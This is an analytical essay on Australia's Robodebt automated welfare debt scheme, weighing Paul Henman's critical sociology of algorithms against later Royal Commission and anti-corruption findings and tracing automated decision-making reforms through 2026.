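Henman also reports that the stress "allegedly" led to at least one suicide. He cites a press article in which the man's mother said that Centrelink knew of his mental health problems and that the algorithm "did not pick up on that". Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Centrelink, wrote to her that DHS had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The news agency AAP reported that the Royal Commission found that DHS had not done so, that its error was not minor, and that the minister's letter was misleading.

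The Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. It also knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent under the scheme in 2017. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister Bill Shorten read out a passage about people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". This is the finding of an inquiry, not a coroner, but it goes well beyond the allegation Henman could report in 2017.

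Henman's explanation that Robodebt ignored Centrelink's own records of who was vulnerable needs some correction. DHS told Glenn that it had kept people with a vulnerability marker out of the automated process, apart from a small number in the pilot and in early July 2016. But the marker was meant to show who might struggle to meet job-search requirements, so someone who fell ill after leaving benefits would not have had one. Markers could also expire automatically. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Centrelink's agency end this practice and speak to the recipient before removing a marker.

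### Compensation

Refunds returned what people had paid but did not compensate them for distress or lost jobs. Members of the class action later appealed against the 2021 settlement, relying on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation to settle that appeal, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

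## What is a critical sociology of algorithms, and what safeguards follow from it?

Henman uses Robodebt to draw wider lessons, as steps towards what his subtitle calls "a critical sociology of algorithms". This means studying automated rules together with the organisations that run them and the people who have to deal with them. He proposes two principles. The first is that algorithms are socio-technical, in that they combine technology with the organisations, rules and people around it, and the two sides are hard to separate. The second is that an algorithm changes the process it automates, so replacing an official's procedure with software is "not like with like".

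### Questions for a researcher

The first principle yields most of the questions that Henman wants researchers to ask:

- Does the algorithm perform to its specification, robustly and at a reasonable cost?
- What is it for, beyond its technical task?
- What do its categories of data assume, and what do they leave out?
- How does it make users interact with it?
- Do people treat its output as unquestionably correct?

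The second principle adds a comparison with the older process, to find out which duties and rights changed when the software took over.

One of Henman's questions is whether an algorithm meets its specification. Glenn found that the OCI largely did what DHS had designed it to do, including averaging, but the system did not comply with the Social Security Act. Henman mentions legal standards only as something the technical analysis "could also include", with privacy and accessibility as his examples, so a researcher who followed his list could record a success. An analysis of a public agency's system should first compare the specification with the statute.

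His question about users works better. It draws on the sociologist Steve Woolgar, who argued in a 1990 study of usability trials that designers "configure" the user by deciding who the user is and limiting what they can do. The OCI suited a recipient who read their myGov messages, had kept years of payslips and understood that an annual total, once confirmed, could be used to fill in their income for 26 fortnights. Such a person could get a correct result, but many recipients did not fit that description, and a check of the system's arithmetic would not have revealed this.

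Henman also cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that arrangements of power can be built into a technical design.

### Was Robodebt political from birth?

The paper's boldest claim, that Robodebt "was born as a political actor, but clothed in technical efficiency and objectivity", draws on Winner's idea. Henman points out that Robodebt was a budget savings measure introduced by a government that had attacked public debt while in opposition. He also describes how the government defended it. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, said in January 2017 that "the system is working". Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, blamed recipients for the problems, and Centrelink released personal information about some people who had publicly criticised it.

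The defence is weak evidence about how the scheme began, since ministers also defend ordinary administrative blunders. The scheme's origin in the budget is better evidence, and documents that Henman did not have now provide more detail. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported in March 2026 that DHS officers developed the plan in late 2014 as the "PAYG Clean Up", after the pay-as-you-go tax that employers withhold from wages. DHS sent it to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, on 12 February 2015. The Royal Commission found that this document tied the online process to the planned number of interventions and about $1 billion in savings. It also found that the document identified two problems with averaging, which would probably give wrong fortnightly figures and needed a change in the law.

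Morrison authorised further work eight days later. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on budget measures, approved the plan. It was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging, and it stated that no legislation was needed.

The NACC found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, told two DSS officers on 27 February that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging and added that the OCI would not change how income was assessed. He knew the plan could not work without averaging because DHS lacked the staff to investigate so many cases by hand, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

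The added statement bears directly on Henman's second principle. Both the Royal Commission and the NACC accepted that two other DHS officers honestly believed averaging by computer changed nothing. Compliance officers had long averaged incomes as a last resort, and the two DHS officers saw no difference in principle when a computer did it by default. The DSS officers who had first objected accepted this view before the Cabinet committee met. But under the old process an officer had first looked for the employer's records, and the OCI skipped that step. The advice that no new law was needed therefore rested on the belief that the automated process was equivalent to the manual one. This is probably the best evidence for Henman's principle, though he knew none of it when he wrote.

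Henman goes too far when he calls Robodebt "a guise" for redesigning Centrelink's principles and abusing the state's power over vulnerable people. That implies a plan to do these things behind a technical front. The concealment the NACC found was between officials, and the NACC thought the Department of Finance, among others, must have understood that the savings depended on averaging. It blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". This looks more like officials pursuing a savings target with little regard for the law than a disguised attack on recipients, although many recipients would not have noticed the difference.

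### Two inquiries on who intended what

The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Commission found that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal objection had disappeared.

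The NACC examined the six and 33 other witnesses in private. It found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman in 2017, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It was not satisfied that even Withnell had intended to mislead the Cabinet committee. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

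The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The NACC had to decide whether each person had acted corruptly, and it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration". But they do disagree about Morrison. The NACC reasoned that a minister with 51 proposals to present had to rely on his departments' final advice. If he had asked about the law, DSS would probably have told him that it now understood the plan better. That seems plausible. The NACC also argued that an experienced politician who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because it would soon have come out. This argument is weaker, since the 2014 legal advice stayed out of public view for years.

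Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC's report showed that his evidence about the long practice of averaging "was not untrue". This overstates the result. The Royal Commission had rejected his evidence that officials told him of the practice. The NACC found that the practice existed but said it did not need to decide whether anyone had told him.

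Henman's claim about political origins does not depend on who was right about Morrison, because a savings measure is political even if every minister who approved it acted honestly. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that the outcome lets ministers escape responsibility for such choices by saying "I was not advised".

### The objection that Robodebt contained no AI

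Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Adelaide, told the Law Society Journal that Robodebt had nothing to do with machine learning. He said computers had automated "the application of a really bad decision". If he is right, the fault lay with people, and a sociology of algorithms might seem the wrong way to study it.

Van den Hengel is right that Robodebt used no AI, but Henman never says it did. The paper is about fixed rules and the organisation that ran them, so its subject includes the failures of officials and ministers. Van den Hengel also claims that AI "wouldn't have made that decision", which is hard to reconcile with his view that automation amplifies whatever people decide.

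It is harder to say whether "algorithm" explains anything about Robodebt that "policy" does not. The policy alone explains why the debts were unlawful, since officers had averaged income by default in 2015-16 without the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI).

Automation influenced the scale of the policy even before the software was in use, because DHS could not have promised the same savings from manual investigations. The software also limited what recipients could tell DHS, because an online form accepts only the answers its designers have allowed for.

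Henman stretches the word "algorithm" by using "the Robodebt algorithm" for faults that include instructions given to staff by memo. His own term "socio-technical" better describes this mixture of technical and human faults.

### Technical and organisational causes

Five information systems researchers, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2022), reached a similar view in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, which models how the programme began, kept going and lost its legitimacy. Their co-author Shirley Gregor explains in *Robo-don't misuse algorithmic decision-making systems* (ANU College of Business and Economics) that poor software had disastrous effects because top management failed to act when the defects became obvious. The study identifies three ways in which the system restricted people, all of which Henman had described in 2017: it reduced human oversight, reversed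 the burden of proof and made recipients serve themselves online.

A later teaching case, *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023), reports that DHS largely excluded the ATO, legal experts, the government's Digital Transformation Agency and the public sector unions from Robodebt's design. One customer service officer told a union that they first heard of the scheme on television.

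They also call Centrelink a socio-technical system, but they take the idea from management research going back to the 1960s, not from Henman. In that tradition, a change to one part of an organisation requires matching changes in the others. This version is more useful in practice than Henman's because it suggests where to look for problems. For example, DHS introduced a system that would confuse many people but did not prepare its call centres for them, and the resulting calls overloaded the staff.

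The phrase "unintended consequences" understates DHS's responsibility. A Cabinet committee approved the plan in March 2015, although Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace the crackdown to a newly elected government in 2016. The NACC found that Withnell intended default averaging to be central to the plan. Perhaps nobody wanted false debts, but if the Royal Commission read the February 2015 document correctly, DHS had acknowledged in writing that the figures would probably be wrong.

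### Henman's safeguards

Henman gives his practical proposals only a few short paragraphs. He proposes that agencies that govern by algorithm should have to publish clear documentation, such as flow charts and database specifications, explaining how the algorithm works, its purpose, its assumptions and its data. At the very least, they should allow access to commented code, which includes notes explaining what each part of the program does.

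Henman also calls for new citizen rights, comparable to the privacy and data protection rights that followed earlier computerisation, but he doesn't say what they should be. He says Robodebt failed to protect natural justice and due process. Those rights already existed, so recipients arguably needed a way to enforce them more than they needed new rights.

A published flow chart with a box for "no reply: use the average" would have shown a welfare lawyer the problem in July 2016, months before journalists worked it out from recipients' stories. But publication might not have stopped DHS, which kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the method became public.

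The Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1 overlaps with much of Henman's documentation. The Commission asked the Commonwealth to consider legislation that would create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions say so on their websites, explain the process in plain language, make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and give people a clear path to a review.

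Recommendation 17.2 is that the Commonwealth consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality, fairness and usability. Henman does not propose this. An auditor can find faults that no recipient can see, but it needs honest answers, which the Ombudsman did not get from DSS.

The NACC thought the most effective protection would come before the Cabinet committee sees a proposal. If DHS had obtained competent independent legal advice, the OCI would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation, "if at all". The Royal Commission had recommended changes to the budget process, including such advice, and in February 2026 the prime minister's department told the NACC that agencies had implemented them. Independent legal advice may be the safeguard that best fits what went wrong in 2015, and would apply equally to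 a scheme run on paper.

### Reform up to December 2026

The government responded to the Royal Commission in November 2023. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a legal framework for automated decision-making (ADM) between November 2024 and January 2025.

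In July 2026 the government promised the framework again, as one of five AI safety priorities, and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the federal information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with the authority to use ADM and reported in January 2026 that only four disclosed using it. Another nine mentioned ADM without confirming they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on it. More than eight years after Henman asked for flow charts, most of these agencies did not tell the public whether they automated decisions.

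Automation also spread to other services. From November 2025, a mandatory tool classified older people for aged care funding. Human assessors collected the information it used but could not override the result. iTnews reports that the health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool. The government later introduced a fix that covers only "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

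A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would go further than the OCI by letting computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that these decisions would be harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the bill had passed a vote in parliament by late August.

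Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own ADM bill on 7 September 2026. It would set one standard for the whole federal government, including openness about where agencies use ADM, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. Chaney says that the Royal Commission recommended a legislated framework, but it recommended only that the Commonwealth consider one.

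A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament, lists further measures:

- a risk assessment before an agency automates a decision;
- a meaningful explanation for the person affected;
- a public register of systems;
- audits by the Ombudsman;
- a general ban on automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions.

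The register and the explanations come close to what Henman wanted, and the audits would put recommendation 17.2 into practice. The ban on automating discretion might not have covered the OCI at all, because DHS could have argued that averaging was a fixed rule. A risk assessment would have helped only if the people who wrote it had understood the law better than Withnell's branch did.

In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the system's unlawful decisions.

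Neither reform appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Attorney-General's framework was still a promise, and OPAX listed Chaney's bill as before parliament, with no vote and no recorded progress since the day she introduced it. The House had removed four of her five other bills on the site from its agenda.
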